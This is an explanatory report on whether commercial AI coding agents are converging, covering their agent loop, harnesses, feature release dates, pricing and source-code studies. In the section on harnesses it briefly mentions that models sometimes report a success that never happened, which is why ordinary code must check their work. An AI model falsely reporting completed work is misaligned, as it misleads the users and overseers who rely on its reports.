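# Are AI coding agents becoming the same product, and has this happened before?

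## What coding agents are, and what convergence and novelty would mean

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads code, edits files and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a software task. The user describes the task in ordinary language and the agent changes the project directly, whereas earlier chatbots gave advice or a snippet to paste in. Two kinds of firm sell coding agents. Model developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train their own language models. Tool makers such as Cursor and Cognition began by selling developer tools built on other firms' models. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first coding agents to around 2023 and their wide use to early 2025. It cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures of $34 billion in annualised spending on AI coding applications by September 2026, compared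 with about $4.4 billion in 2025.

People who try several of these products often remark on how alike they are. In *What's Next for Agentic Coding Products?*, the developer laike9m wrote that OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Antigravity "look and feel almost identical", and posted a screenshot of each. The makers emphasize how their products differ from earlier tools. Anthropic's manual page *How Claude Code works* contrasts the company's agent with older code assistants that see only the file the user has open. Both claims are hard to check as stated, because "the same" and "new" can each mean several things.

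### One bug, followed through the loop

Suppose an online shop lists its products ten to a page, and one of the tests for its catalogue code has started to fail. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code and compares the result with the right answer. This one fetches page 1, which should contain the first ten products, but gets the eleventh to the twentieth. A programmer opens a coding agent in the project's folder and asks it to fix the failing test.

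The agent first builds a prompt, a long text containing its standing instructions, a list of the tools available to the model, any notes the project keeps for agents in a file such as AGENTS.md, and the programmer's request. It sends this to the model. The model can only return text, so it cannot open a file or run anything itself. Here it returns a request to run the tests. The software around the model runs them, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back. The model's next reply is a request to search the project for the function that the failing test calls. The search finds a file, and in another round the software adds the file's contents to the prompt. The relevant lines are `start = page * size` and `end = (page + 1) * size`.

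Pages are numbered from one, but positions in the product list are numbered from zero, so page 1 begins ten products too late. The model returns an edit that changes the first line to `start = (page - 1) * size`. The software writes the edit to disk and, at the model's next request, runs the test again. The test still fails, now with twenty products instead of the expected ten, because the edit moved the start of the page back but not the end. The error message goes into the prompt like everything else, and the model returns a second edit, `end = page * size`, after which the tests pass. The model's next reply contains only a short note on the fix and no tool request, so the run ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same stopping rule for OpenAI's agent. The programmer then reviews the two changed lines and keeps or discards them.

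The details are invented, but Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, gave a very similar bug to Ark, a small agent built for research and teaching. Ark, whose central loop is 18 lines of code, fixed it in six tool calls and 18 seconds. It solved eight of Valente's ten tasks, with one attempt at each. One of the two tasks it failed was to make the shop reject orders that lacked a customer or products. Ark's patch passed every test the agent could see but failed a hidden one, because a customer record without an identifier still produced the wrong kind of error. A run ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the bug is fixed.

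The model also keeps no memory between calls, so the agent must resend the relevant history each time. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the context window, which is the most text the model can handle at once. Ark resends only its four latest steps, with a summary of which files it has read and which searches it has run. Codex resends the whole conversation until it passes a set length, then replaces it with a shorter version. Two products can therefore run the same loop but work from quite different records of what they have done.

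### The model and the harness

In the pagination example, the harness did everything except produce the returned text. The harness is every part of a coding agent except the model: the loop, the tools, the handling of context, the permissions and the points where users can add extensions. Some papers call it a "scaffold". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

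De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, offers a stricter test with four conditions. A harness must have a loop, tools that let the model perceive and change something outside itself, active control over what enters the model's context, and at least one check or limit that does not depend on the model's obedience. The fourth condition is needed because models sometimes report a success that never happened. De Macedo considers an instruction not to do so the weakest safeguard available, so ordinary code has to do the checking, as the test run did in the shop example. The test does not require, for example, a user interface or any particular model.

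*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that harness code changes much faster than models do, and that an update can alter the tools, the context or when the loop ends without changing the model. A user who finds a product worse than last month cannot tell from that alone whether the model or the harness changed. The two are also not fully independent, since developers have reportedly trained some models for use with a particular harness. Such a model may perform less well in a rival product.

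### Where people meet an agent

Programmers use coding agents in four places. The first is an editor or an integrated development environment (IDE), which combines an editor with tools for building, running and debugging code. The agent usually appears there in a panel beside the files. A terminal agent takes typed requests on a command line. A desktop app can show several agents at once, each working on its own task. A cloud agent works on a remote machine and returns its changes for review, often as a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that other people examine before it becomes part of the project.

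These interfaces run on much the same software. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has the same loop and tools everywhere, and only where the code runs and how the user sees it vary. Bolin describes the command-line, cloud and editor versions of Codex as sharing one harness. Van der Lee (2026), in *Cursor vs Claude Code vs Codex*, recalls that buyers could once sort the products by whether they worked in a terminal or an editor, and on the user's machine or in the cloud. By November 2026, according to the vendors' documentation, the three overlapped on both counts. Van der Lee still lists a third question for buyers, whether they want one provider's models or several.

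### Six levels of sameness

Convergence here means that rival products become measurably more alike over time. Showing this requires the same measurement at two dates. A pair of matching screenshots is not enough, because the products may always have been alike. A claim of convergence also has to specify which of the six levels below it refers to, since rivals could easily grow alike on one while drifting apart on another.

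| Level | Would count for convergence | Would count against it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Products that began in one place now offer all four, with similar controls | Makers keep to different places, or new kinds of screen appear faster than rivals match them | Dated release notes and manuals |
| Harness design | Later versions share more of their loop, tools, context handling and permission rules than earlier ones did | The feature lists match but the mechanisms beneath them stay different | Source code at fixed versions |
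| File formats and protocols | A project's instructions and extensions work unchanged in a rival product | Vendors keep private formats, or add features that break elsewhere | Source code, manuals, files in public repositories |
| Performance | With the same model, the gap between products on the same tasks shrinks | The same model does clearly better in one product than in another, year after year | Controlled tests |
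| Price | The cost of one finished task moves towards a common figure | Equal subscriptions buy very unequal amounts of work | Price lists, usage limits, measured costs |
| Business position | Model developers and tool makers come to sell the same things and control the same inputs | One group still has to buy something essential from the other, such as models | Acquisitions, supply disputes, surveys of customers |

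Performance is the hardest of the six to measure. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) explains that benchmark scores come from complete agents, so they mix the model's ability with the effects of the harness. Two products that run the same model may score alike entirely because of the model, and a gap between products that run different models reveals little about either harness. A fair test of the harness compares products running the same model. It also needs tasks of the right difficulty, because a test that every product passes can't show differences between them.

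Prices can fall without converging in relative terms. If every product's price halves, buyers pay less, but the ratio of the highest price to the lowest stays the same.

Similarity at one level also does not establish similarity at another. Screenshots such as laike9m's are evidence about the interface, which is probably the easiest thing in the table to copy. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven systems but did not run them on a shared set of tasks, so their findings cover structure but not performance. Surveys and public repositories can show whether programmers treat the products as interchangeable, though people may keep using a tool out of habit long after their reasons for choosing it have gone.

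### Four routes to likeness

If the products have grown alike on some level, this could have happened in at least four ways, and Barbaste and colleagues found some evidence of each.

Engineers who face the same problem may reach the same answer independently. For example, a long list of tools takes up room in the prompt, so both Claude Code and Codex leave out some tool descriptions until the model needs them. Barbaste and colleagues treat this as independent discovery. Imitation is easier to identify. Codex copied Claude Code's names for hooks exactly. A hook is a user's own command that the harness runs at a set point, such as before a file edit. Hermes, an open-source agent, has comments in its source code crediting rivals for several of its parts.

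The third route is agreed standards. Nine of the eleven systems read skills, which are folders of instructions and optional scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. Each skill is described in a SKILL.md file. Eight systems support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect an agent to outside tools and data. Six use the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which lets an editor or another program run a coding agent. Products that share a standard are compatible at the interface it covers, but their internal designs can still differ to any degree.

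Finally, products can be similar because they started from the same code. Alibaba's Qwen Code began as a copy of Google's open-source Gemini CLI. Such a copy is most similar to the original on the first day and tends to become less similar afterwards, so it can increase the number of similar products without any two having converged.

It is hard to tell which route led two agents to the same design. Valente compared Ark with Codex and with OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, and found the same control structure in all three, a simple loop in which the model's output determines which tool runs next. This match is weak evidence that the problem forces the design, because Valente had studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's articles about their own agents, had set out to follow a published research pattern called ReAct (short for "reason and act"), and had used Codex to write almost all of Ark's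 code.

The same doubt applies to the commercial products. Between December 2024 and September 2025, Anthropic published four articles of advice on building agents, and the harnesses of the four model developers studied by Barbaste and colleagues largely fit that advice. The researchers leave open whether the vendors followed the guidance or reached the same conclusions independently, and suggest interviewing the engineers to find out. Source code can prove copying when a copied name or comment survives, but it can hardly prove that developers never looked at each other's work. The evidence on Claude Code is further limited because it comes from a circulated March 2026 snapshot of the source, not an official release.

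### Two questions about novelty

This section separates two questions about novelty. The first is whether coding agents can do things that earlier attempts to automate programming could not, and the evidence is the record of those attempts since the 1950s. The second is whether it is new for rivals to settle on one design. Economists call this outcome a dominant design, meaning the product form that most firms in a market adopt after a period of varied experiments. The evidence on the second question comes from economic theory and the history of other developer tools, especially the IDE. Neither answer determines the other, so a tool without precedent could still go through an ordinary shake-out.

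A yes or no answer to the first question would hide too much, because programs from 1965 and 2026 may require similar things from the user but differ greatly in what they can do to a project. Six criteria allow a comparison across the decades.

1. Form of the request. The user may have to supply a formal specification, a diagram or a plain sentence. Valente's tasks for Ark read like ordinary bug reports and did not name the files to change.
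2. Range of tasks. Some tools handle one narrow kind of job. Ark's ten tasks included bug fixes, reorganisations of existing code and new features, all for the same program.
3. Ability to act on the project. A tool may only print code for a person to paste in, or it may edit and run the project directly. Today's agents vary here too: Claude Code can run any command that the user could type, while Ark has five tools and works on a temporary copy.
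4. Checking of its own work. The second edit in the pagination example happened because the agent ran the test and used the error. A tool without that step leaves the discovery of mistakes to the user.
5. Length of unsupervised work. What matters is what starts a run, what stops it and how much happens in between. In the simplest pattern in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user's prompt starts the run, and it stops when the model's output marks the task as complete or asks for more information.
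6. Who answers for the result. Ark shows its patch and waits for approval before it applies anything. Claude Code has a manual mode that asks before each edit or command, but recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking. The fewer steps a person approves along the way, the more rests on whoever accepts the finished change.

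## The products and when each gained its features

Published counts of coding agents differ. OpenChamber's *AI coding agents in 2026* (2026) described 36 tools in September, Brethof AI's *awesome-ai-coding-agents* listed 26 in October, and an index kept by Amplifying, a site that tracks AI tools, ranks 47. This is partly because it is unclear what counts as a coding agent. OpenChamber's team, which discloses that it makes one of the 36, included programs that only provide an interface to another company's agent, and services that host the applications they generate.

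Seven products come up repeatedly in arguments about whether AI coding agents are becoming the same product: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Antigravity, GitHub Copilot, Devin and Kiro. Each comes from a different firm, and they did not all start as the same kind of tool.

### Where the seven began

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, introduced Copilot in 2021. It suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed, mainly in VS Code, Microsoft's free editor, but could not act on a project by itself. GitHub added an agent mode in February 2025, a cloud agent in May and a terminal version in September. In May 2026 it added a preview of its Agents window to the stable version of VS Code (GitHub, 2026). The window is separate from the editor and lets a user assign tasks to agents across several projects.

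Cursor also began as an editor. The startup Anysphere launched it in 2023, and professional developers quickly adopted it, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025). It is a fork of VS Code, a copy of the source code that another team develops separately. The company chose a fork over an extension so that it could shape the interface itself (Truell and Asif, *Meet the new Cursor*). In the spring of 2025, Cursor added agents that run on remote machines, first as a preview and then for all users (Cursor, *Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*). A terminal agent followed in August. Version 2.0 in October brought Composer, the company's first model for agent work, and version 3 in April 2026 added a window that lists every local and cloud agent. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product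 Grok Build at the end of November, but the product kept Cursor's harness (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Nearly all the comparisons published so far use the old name.

Cognition started with a cloud agent, Devin, which it announced in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Users gave Devin tasks in a chat window, and it worked on its own machine. Cognition gained an editor in July 2025 by buying Windsurf, another fork of VS Code, and renamed it Devin Desktop on 2 June 2026. *AI Coding Tools*, by theaiengineer, describes its main screen as a board on which every local and cloud agent appears as a card. More unusually, Devin Desktop supports ACP, so users can run Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode inside it in place of Cognition's own agent, according to a June survey by Vaughan (2026), whose site concentrates on Codex.

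Google announced Antigravity in November 2025. It had one view for editing code and another, the Manager Surface, for starting several agents and watching their progress. According to The New Stack's *Cursor, Claude Code, and Codex are merging into one AI coding stack* (2026), Antigravity grew out of a $2.4 billion deal in which Google licensed technology from Windsurf and hired some of its key staff. Devin Desktop also came from Windsurf.

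Google already had two other coding agents by then. Jules takes an issue from GitHub, works on it on a cloud machine and opens a pull request, while Gemini CLI ran in the terminal. On 19 May 2026 Google released Antigravity 2.0, a suite that includes a desktop app, a terminal program and an interface for agents that Google hosts. Codersera, which places engineers with clients, describes the terminal program, Antigravity CLI, as the successor to Gemini CLI. Vaughan gives 18 June as the cutoff for Gemini CLI, so teams using it had thirty days to switch.

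Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Kiro, also an editor, in July 2025. Kiro turns a request into written requirements, then into a technical design and a list of tasks, and the user can correct each document before the agent writes any code. AWS added a terminal version in November 2025 and a preview of a cloud agent in December. Since May 2026, Kiro has been able to run several tasks from one specification at once.

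The two remaining products began in the terminal. Anthropic launched Claude Code there in February 2025 (Sacra, *Anthropic's Claude Code vs Cursor*), then added editor extensions, a cloud version and access through its desktop app. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 and added a cloud version in May, an editor extension in August and a Mac app in February 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI made Codex part of ChatGPT, though the terminal version is still available separately. Vaughan (2026), in *The Super App Gambit*, interprets this as a bet that most developers prefer one interface for everything.

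Some of the similarity among these products is inherited. Four of the five editors in the group (Cursor, Windsurf, Antigravity's original editor and Kiro) are modified copies of the fifth, VS Code, which is the main editor for Copilot. Their file trees, tabs and side panels matched from the day each one launched, so this resemblance is not evidence that the products are becoming more alike.

The newer interfaces are better evidence of convergence. laike9m groups the Codex app, Cursor 3 and Antigravity 2.0 as "agent command center apps", which are organized around a list of running agents, as an editor is organized around files. Codex never had its own editor to build on, and Cursor's developers wrote their new interface from scratch, yet all three products arrived at much the same layout between February and May 2026.

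### When each feature arrived

Each date below is the feature's first public release, including previews. "By" means the feature existed on that date but may have launched earlier. A dash means the launch date is missing, though the product may still have the feature.

| Product | Terminal | Editor | Desktop screen for several agents | Cloud runs | Parallel agents or subagents | Choice of other firms' models | Own model |
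|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Feb 2025 | May 2025 | Nov 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jul 2025 | No | From launch |
| Codex | Apr 2025 | Aug 2025 | Feb 2026 | May 2025 | By Apr 2026 | Only by custom setup | From launch |
| Cursor | Aug 2025 | 2023 | Oct 2025 | May 2025 | Oct 2025 | From launch | Oct 2025 |
| Antigravity | Jun 2025, as Gemini CLI | Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 | May 2025, as Jules | Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 | From launch |
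| GitHub Copilot | Sep 2025 | 2021; agent mode Feb 2025 | May 2026 | May 2025 | By mid-2026 | Oct 2024 | Nov 2025, adapted from an OpenAI model |
| Devin | – | Nov 2024, as Windsurf | By Jun 2026 | Mar 2024 | By Jun 2026 | Nov 2024, in Windsurf | May 2025, in Windsurf |
| Kiro | Nov 2025 | Jul 2025 | – | Dec 2025 | May 2026 | Jul 2025 | – |

Testing whether the products converged requires comparing them at two dates, which the table allows. At the end of February 2025, only four of the seven products existed. Claude Code worked mainly in the terminal, Cursor and Copilot in an editor, and Devin in the cloud. By the end of December 2025, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Copilot and Kiro all ran in a terminal, an editor and the cloud, and Google covered all three with three separate products. Within ten months, where an agent ran was no longer a reliable way to tell the products apart.

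Rivals took up to nine months to follow Claude Code into the terminal, where it launched in February 2025. Cursor's version came out on 7 August, a little under six months later, according to Terminal Trove's *Cursor CLI*. Kiro's was the last of six, in November. If we count firms instead of products, GitHub was last, after seven months, because Amazon, which makes Kiro, had offered an agent in the command line of its older Q Developer product since March. Claude Code was not the first terminal agent of any kind, since the open-source program Aider dates from 2023.

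Cloud runs took much longer to spread. Devin was announced in March 2024, and Kiro's cloud agent entered preview twenty-one months later, in December 2025. No other firm in the table followed Devin for the first fourteen months. Then OpenAI, Google, GitHub and Cursor all released cloud agents in May 2025. These four can hardly have copied one another's finished products, since they released them in the same month. They may all have been responding to Devin, or models may have become good enough around then to run unattended, but the dates don't show which.

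Of the three features, the desktop screen for managing several agents spread fastest. Cursor's editor gained a sidebar for this on 29 October 2025, and Cognition had a comparable screen by 2 June 2026, so six firms shipped one within about seven months. Three features are too few to show that imitation is speeding up, and Kiro is missing from the count for the desktop screen.

Cursor 2.0, released in October 2025, could run eight agents in parallel, according to its changelog, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*. bTaskee (2026) dates this feature to February 2026, when it says every major tool shipped multi-agent support within the same two weeks.

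The column for parallel agents also gives the same tick to three different features. In Cursor 2.0, up to eight agents worked on the same prompt, each in its own copy of the code, and the user could pick the best attempt. Claude Code's subagents divide a job between them, and theaiengineer describes a later form in which the agent writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of subagents in the background towards one goal. Kiro runs tasks that its written plan has already separated. A programmer with one hard bug would want Cursor's version, while someone who has to make the same change in four hundred files would want Claude Code's. The tick doesn't show how often the merged result works.

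Vendors also choose what to announce and what to call it. Cursor renamed "Background Agents" to "Cloud Agents" in version 2.0, so someone reading the changelogs could mistake one feature for two. Previews make a firm look earlier than it was for most customers. Devin had a waiting list until December 2024, and counting from that date reduces the lag for cloud runs from twenty-one months to twelve. The table is good evidence that firms pursued the same features, but it would take controlled tests to show whether those features are equally good.

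### Models of their own, and claims to be first

The last column also doesn't show that two rivals advertising models of their own built them on the work of one supplier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Tool makers used to depend entirely on models from other firms, and theaiengineer summarises the change since then under the heading "Everyone Became a Model Maker". Truell and Asif call Composer 2 Cursor's "own frontier coding model", but The New Stack adds that Cursor built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Cognition's SWE-2.1, announced in November 2026, is also the result of further training on an open-weight Moonshot model, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Developer tools*. This approach makes Cursor and Cognition less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is a smaller step towards independence than training a model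 from scratch.

Vendors' claims of novelty deserve the same check against dates. Truell and Asif present Cursor 3 as part of a "third era of software development", in which fleets of agents work autonomously. The forecast may prove right, but it makes the product sound newer than it was. Google had shipped a screen for managing several agents more than four months earlier, and OpenAI's Codex app was already two months old. GitHub, which arrived later still, used similar language in May 2026 for its "agent-first experience focused on completing tasks rather than editing code". Anthropic contrasts Claude Code with assistants that see only the open file, which is accurate about the tools of 2022 or 2023 but doesn't distinguish Claude Code from any of the six rivals in the table.

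Cognition has the best case on timing, because no other product in the table ran unattended in the cloud in March 2024. The term "software engineer" can't be confirmed by a date, because it describes a job. Claims about speed are harder still to assess. Cursor's changelog describes the first Composer as four times faster than "similarly intelligent models" without naming one, and AWS's claim of a fourfold gain in throughput for Kiro's parallel tasks compares Kiro only with itself.

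### Prices

Anthropic and Cursor both sell plans at $20 and $200 a month, but Anthropic's middle plan costs $100 and Cursor's costs $60, so reports that three firms have settled on $20, $100 and $200 are partly right. *The 2026 Agentic Coding Landscape* (Vaughan, 2026) lists Claude Pro at $20 and the two Max plans at $100 and $200. ChangeRadar's *Cursor*, which recorded the company's price page on 9 September 2026, lists Pro+ at $60, Ultra at $200 and the teams plan at $40 a user. It also lists the basic Pro plan at $60, evidently by mistake, since Terminal Trove puts the cheapest paid plan at $20.

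Anthropic and Cursor also offer about the same increase in usage with their top plans. Anthropic launched its Max plans with five and twenty times the usage of Pro, and Cursor rates its larger plans at roughly three and twenty times.

| Plan | Price per month | Usage, as a multiple of the firm's own $20 plan | Price per multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| Claude Max, smaller | $100 | 5 | $20 |
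| Claude Max, larger | $200 | 20 | $10 |
| Cursor Pro | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| Cursor Pro+ | $60 | about 3 | about $20 |
| Cursor Ultra | $200 | about 20 | about $10 |

At both Anthropic and Cursor, the middle plan has the same unit price as the basic plan, and the top plan halves it. But the unit is each firm's own basic allowance, and the price lists don't show how the two allowances compare. A subscriber paying Anthropic $200 could get half or twice as much finished work as one paying Cursor $200.

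The coding agents may share the same prices because they adopted those of chatbots, rather than because they compete with each other. OpenAI set $20 for ChatGPT Plus in February 2023 and $200 for ChatGPT Pro in December 2024, before Claude Code or today's Codex existed. OpenAI later included Codex in those subscriptions.

Other products differed in price even at the entry level. In Vaughan's list from March 2026, Kiro cost about $20, Windsurf cost $15 and Antigravity was free during its public preview. The free preview is a promotion, so it is weak evidence of what Google will eventually charge.

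### Converging or layering

*The Great Convergence* (Vaughan, 2026) makes the broadest case for convergence, arguing that every coding agent now runs the same pipeline. Vaughan's examples include subagents that return only a summary of their work and a shift towards searching files on demand. Vaughan concedes that the specific algorithms differ.

WWT, a technology services company, makes a narrower claim that is easier to test. It compares the six products other than Kiro and finds that little now separates them in everyday use. It cites as evidence that all six edit several files, run agents in parallel and let users choose among models from several providers. The last point is wrong for at least Claude Code. Amplifying's *Claude Code vs Cursor* lists Anthropic as the only model provider for Claude Code and lists six providers for Cursor. The other two points are ticks of the kind discussed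 above. WWT's conclusion could still be correct, but these features do not establish it.

Other writers reach a similar view from using the products or from looking at business strategy. Yage (2026), in *Yage's Observation*, finds that moving between current harnesses has become seamless, though the essay treats Cursor, Claude Code and OpenCode as the comparable group and describes Antigravity as stagnating. The investment research firm Sacra, in *Codex Competes With Claude Code*, sees OpenAI using a terminal program, editor support and desktop software to match Anthropic's workflow. The release dates support this for the terminal, where Codex followed Claude Code by two months, but Anthropic followed OpenAI into the cloud by five months.

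The New Stack took the opposite position in April 2026: "The tools are not converging. They are layering." It described Cursor 3 as becoming the layer where people manage agents, Claude Code and Codex as the layer that did the work, and a third layer as forming for review. The New Stack's owner, Insight Partners, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The main evidence was a plugin that OpenAI had released at the end of March for using Codex inside Claude Code, a direct competitor. Claude Code users can run one command to have Codex review a change, another to have it challenge the design and look for lost data or faulty access controls, and a third to hand it a whole task. An optional setting makes Codex check Claude's output each time before the work counts as finished. OpenAI warns that this can start long loops between the two agents and quickly use up a subscriber's allowance.

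Some people combine these products. The developer alexcloudstar (2026) prefers Claude Code for large changes and debugging and Cursor for quick work in the editor, and uses both on most days. But joint use is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks. The New Stack argues for having Codex review Claude's code because a second model, trained on different data, doesn't share the first one's assumptions. That reason for using two models would hold even if the harnesses around them were identical. Cursor's `/best-of-n` command, which The New Stack also cites, sends one prompt to several models and compares the results. This makes sense only if the models can substitute for one another.

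The layers already overlapped in April. Cursor had its own agent and model, so it could do the work as well as manage it, and OpenAI had its own app for managing agents. By June, Devin Desktop could run rivals' agents alongside Cognition's. Firms in all the supposed layers were expanding into the others, as we would expect if their businesses were converging.

Attempts to sort the products into types have gone out of date just as fast. In May, Digital Applied (2026) classed Cursor and Kiro as tools locked to an editor, although both had terminal agents by then. Vaughan (2026), in *Three Terminals Meet the Editor*, judged that the terminal agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI had more in common with each other than with Cursor. That was a fair reading of the versions current on 19 April, but Vaughan compared the three agents with Cursor's editor, not its terminal program.

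Approval habits still varied that spring. *The Post-Google I/O Coding Agent Landscape* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the usual Codex session, in which a built-in review agent criticises the changes and the developer approves each action. Claude Code offered a background mode for longer tasks that could run unattended. A table of features would miss this difference in how much a person supervises, because either product can be set up to work either way.

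### What still differs

Model choice is the clearest remaining difference among the main products. Claude Code subscribers get Anthropic's models, and Codex as OpenAI sells it comes with OpenAI's. Cursor, Copilot and Antigravity offer models from several firms, but that choice depends on those firms continuing to supply them. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that the renamed product still offers models from Anthropic and Google, but that access to OpenAI's continues only under an extension with no announced end date.

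Some agents are open source, so anyone can read and change their harness. OpenAI publishes the code of its terminal program, while Claude Code and Cursor are proprietary. SpaceX published the harness of its original Grok Build terminal tool in July 2026. It has since switched that tool to Cursor's harness, so the July code may no longer match what users run.

Independent projects are not tied to any one firm's models. OpenCode, for example, is a terminal agent that works with many providers. OpenHands began in 2024 as OpenDevin, an open attempt to reproduce Devin, and is one of the few products whose developers said from the start that they were imitating another. The French company Mistral released Vibe, an open-source terminal agent, in December 2025 together with new coding models. Alibaba's Qwen Code, the copy of Gemini CLI, is the equivalent agent for the Qwen models. Like Anthropic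 and OpenAI before them, both firms pair a terminal agent with their own models, but with the source code open.

Kiro is designed around a specification, and its parallel tasks come from that document. In most rival products, planning is optional. Cursor 2.0, for instance, lets one model write a plan and another carry it out, but a user can skip the step. Kiro's approach suits work where several people must agree on what to build before anyone builds it. Writing a specification is too much work for a two-line bug fix, and Kiro also has an ordinary chat mode for such cases. Kiro therefore differs from its rivals mainly in emphasis, but this difference is larger than any between Claude Code and Codex in the terminal.

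The widest gap is between products for different users. Replit and the Swedish company Lovable sell app builders to people who may not be able to program. The user describes an application in a web browser, and the service generates it, runs it and puts it online. OpenChamber lists such services alongside editors and terminal agents but warns that they change "different parts of your working day". All seven main products are built for people who can read the changed code and decide whether to accept it. A Lovable customer usually judges the running application instead. A fault that does not show on the screen, such as a database that strangers can read, may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

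## What source-code studies find

Two studies in 2026 compared the source code of coding agents. Release notes can show that two products both have subagents or a planning mode, but source code is needed to tell whether those features work the same way inside.

Barbaste and colleagues read the code of eleven harnesses as they stood in July, about four million lines. Four belong to model developers: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral's Vibe. The other seven are open-source projects: OpenHands, OpenCode, Aider, Hermes, Pi, mini-SWE-agent and OpenClaw. OpenClaw is the exception, an assistant that people message through services such as WhatsApp and Slack and that passes any coding to other agents. The researchers had already read eight of the eleven in April and kept those copies, so they could also look for changes over three months.

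*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) classifies thirteen open-source agents on twelve dimensions, such as how the agent's loop runs, how it finds relevant code and where it executes commands. The paper examines a fixed version of each agent and cites file names and line numbers as evidence. Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, OpenHands, Aider and mini-SWE-agent appear in both samples. Most of Rombaut's other agents are research agents for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported on GitHub.

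Rombaut worked alone and later checked 296 claims against the code. Of these, 267 were confirmed, 19 needed corrections (mostly to line numbers) and 10 were slight simplifications. Both studies used language models to help read the code, and people checked the results. Barbaste and colleagues used Claude Code, one of the eleven systems they compared.

### Seven subsystems

Barbaste and colleagues divide a harness into seven subsystems. The table gives the simplest and fullest version they found of each.

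| Subsystem | What it does | Simplest version | Fullest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with actions and decides when to stop | mini-SWE-agent: a plain loop around one tool | OpenHands: a permanent log of every event, with the option of running several actions at once |
| Model connection | Builds the prompt and communicates with the model's provider | mini-SWE-agent: one library call and one prompt template | Hermes: five kinds of connection and 29 provider profiles |
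| Tools | Define what the agent can do | mini-SWE-agent: shell commands only | Claude Code: 43 tools, many of them loaded on demand |
| Memory and context | Chooses what the model sees and what lasts between sessions | mini-SWE-agent: a history that grows without limit | Codex: a background agent that writes and tidies notes from past sessions |
| Safety and permissions | Decides which actions run, which need approval and which are forbidden | mini-SWE-agent: limits on cost and number of steps | Codex: written rules, a model that reviews risky actions, and a sandbox |
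| Orchestration | Starts other agents and coordinates them | Aider: none | Claude Code: agents that can start agents of their own |
| Extensions | Let users add features | mini-SWE-agent: any Python class with the right methods can replace a part | Pi: a small core, with most features left to extensions |

mini-SWE-agent takes up most of the "simplest" column by design, because its developers wanted the smallest complete harness they could write. Its core is roughly 100 lines, while Codex has about 1.1 million. That contrast is a little unfair, since the first figure leaves out supporting code. Measured by main source tree, the gap is about 5,000 lines against 1.1 million.

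Much of the extra code in the large systems has little to do with fixing bugs. Excluding tests, about three-fifths of OpenCode's code is for its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and a kit for controlling it from other programs. Codex includes a voice feature. mini-SWE-agent's reported benchmark scores are in the same range as those of far larger systems, although with different models.

Even the loop differs between agents. Suppose the agent in the pagination example kept running the same failing test without changing anything. Gemini CLI would stop after five identical calls, while after three, OpenCode would ask the user what to do. Hermes would attach a warning to the test output after two identical failures, but its automatic stop is off by default. Claude Code and Codex have no check for this repetition, so the user would have to notice it.

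Rombaut's sample includes agents that barely have a loop in this sense. Agentless runs ten fixed stages in order, generates a batch of candidate fixes independently and picks one by majority vote. Moatless Tools can explore a tree of possible edits, score the results and return to a more promising branch. Seven of the thirteen agents use the ordinary loop as their main structure, and eleven combine several control methods.

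### Where the designs agree

None of the eleven harnesses runs on a general agent framework. A framework such as LangChain is a library with a ready-made loop, tool registry and memory. Barbaste and colleagues searched every dependency list and import statement for more than a dozen frameworks, and found that each team had written its own loop. Even Gemini CLI does not use Google's own frameworks. OpenCode comes closest to an exception, because it uses a library from Vercel to communicate with models and pass on their tool requests.

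These products most likely avoided frameworks because they make debugging harder. When an agent damages someone's code, its developers need to see exactly what text went to the model, and a framework adds layers of other people's code in between. Anthropic warned about this problem in December 2024. LangChain has since released its own harness, Deep Agents, which has skills, subagents and AGENTS.md support, much like the products that had avoided its libraries.

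None of the eleven searches code by embedding, either. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding search can therefore find related code that shares no words with the query. The coding harnesses mostly search for exact text and file names, and a few also parse the code to find definitions. Exact search suits programming because names in code are precise. In the pagination example, the test contains the name of the function it calls, so a plain text search finds the right file. An embedding index would also go out of date whenever the agent edited a file. OpenClaw does use embeddings by default, but only to search past conversations.

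Whether these two features are absent depends on which agents are studied. Rombaut found that Prometheus runs on LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, and that Moatless Tools searches code by embedding. Neither agent is widely used. Prometheus had about 1,000 stars on GitHub and Moatless Tools about 600, compared with 135,000 for OpenCode. The evidence indicates what the teams behind popular harnesses have chosen, but it doesn't show that a coding agent has to be built their way.

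The systems are also similar in how they handle extensions and connections. Nine of the eleven support skills. In eight of those nine, the harness first gives the model only each skill's name and description, then loads the full instructions when the model selects one. A user can therefore install dozens of skills without filling the context window. Support is also easy to add because a skill is mostly ordinary text. Pi has no special tool for skills and lets the model open the file.

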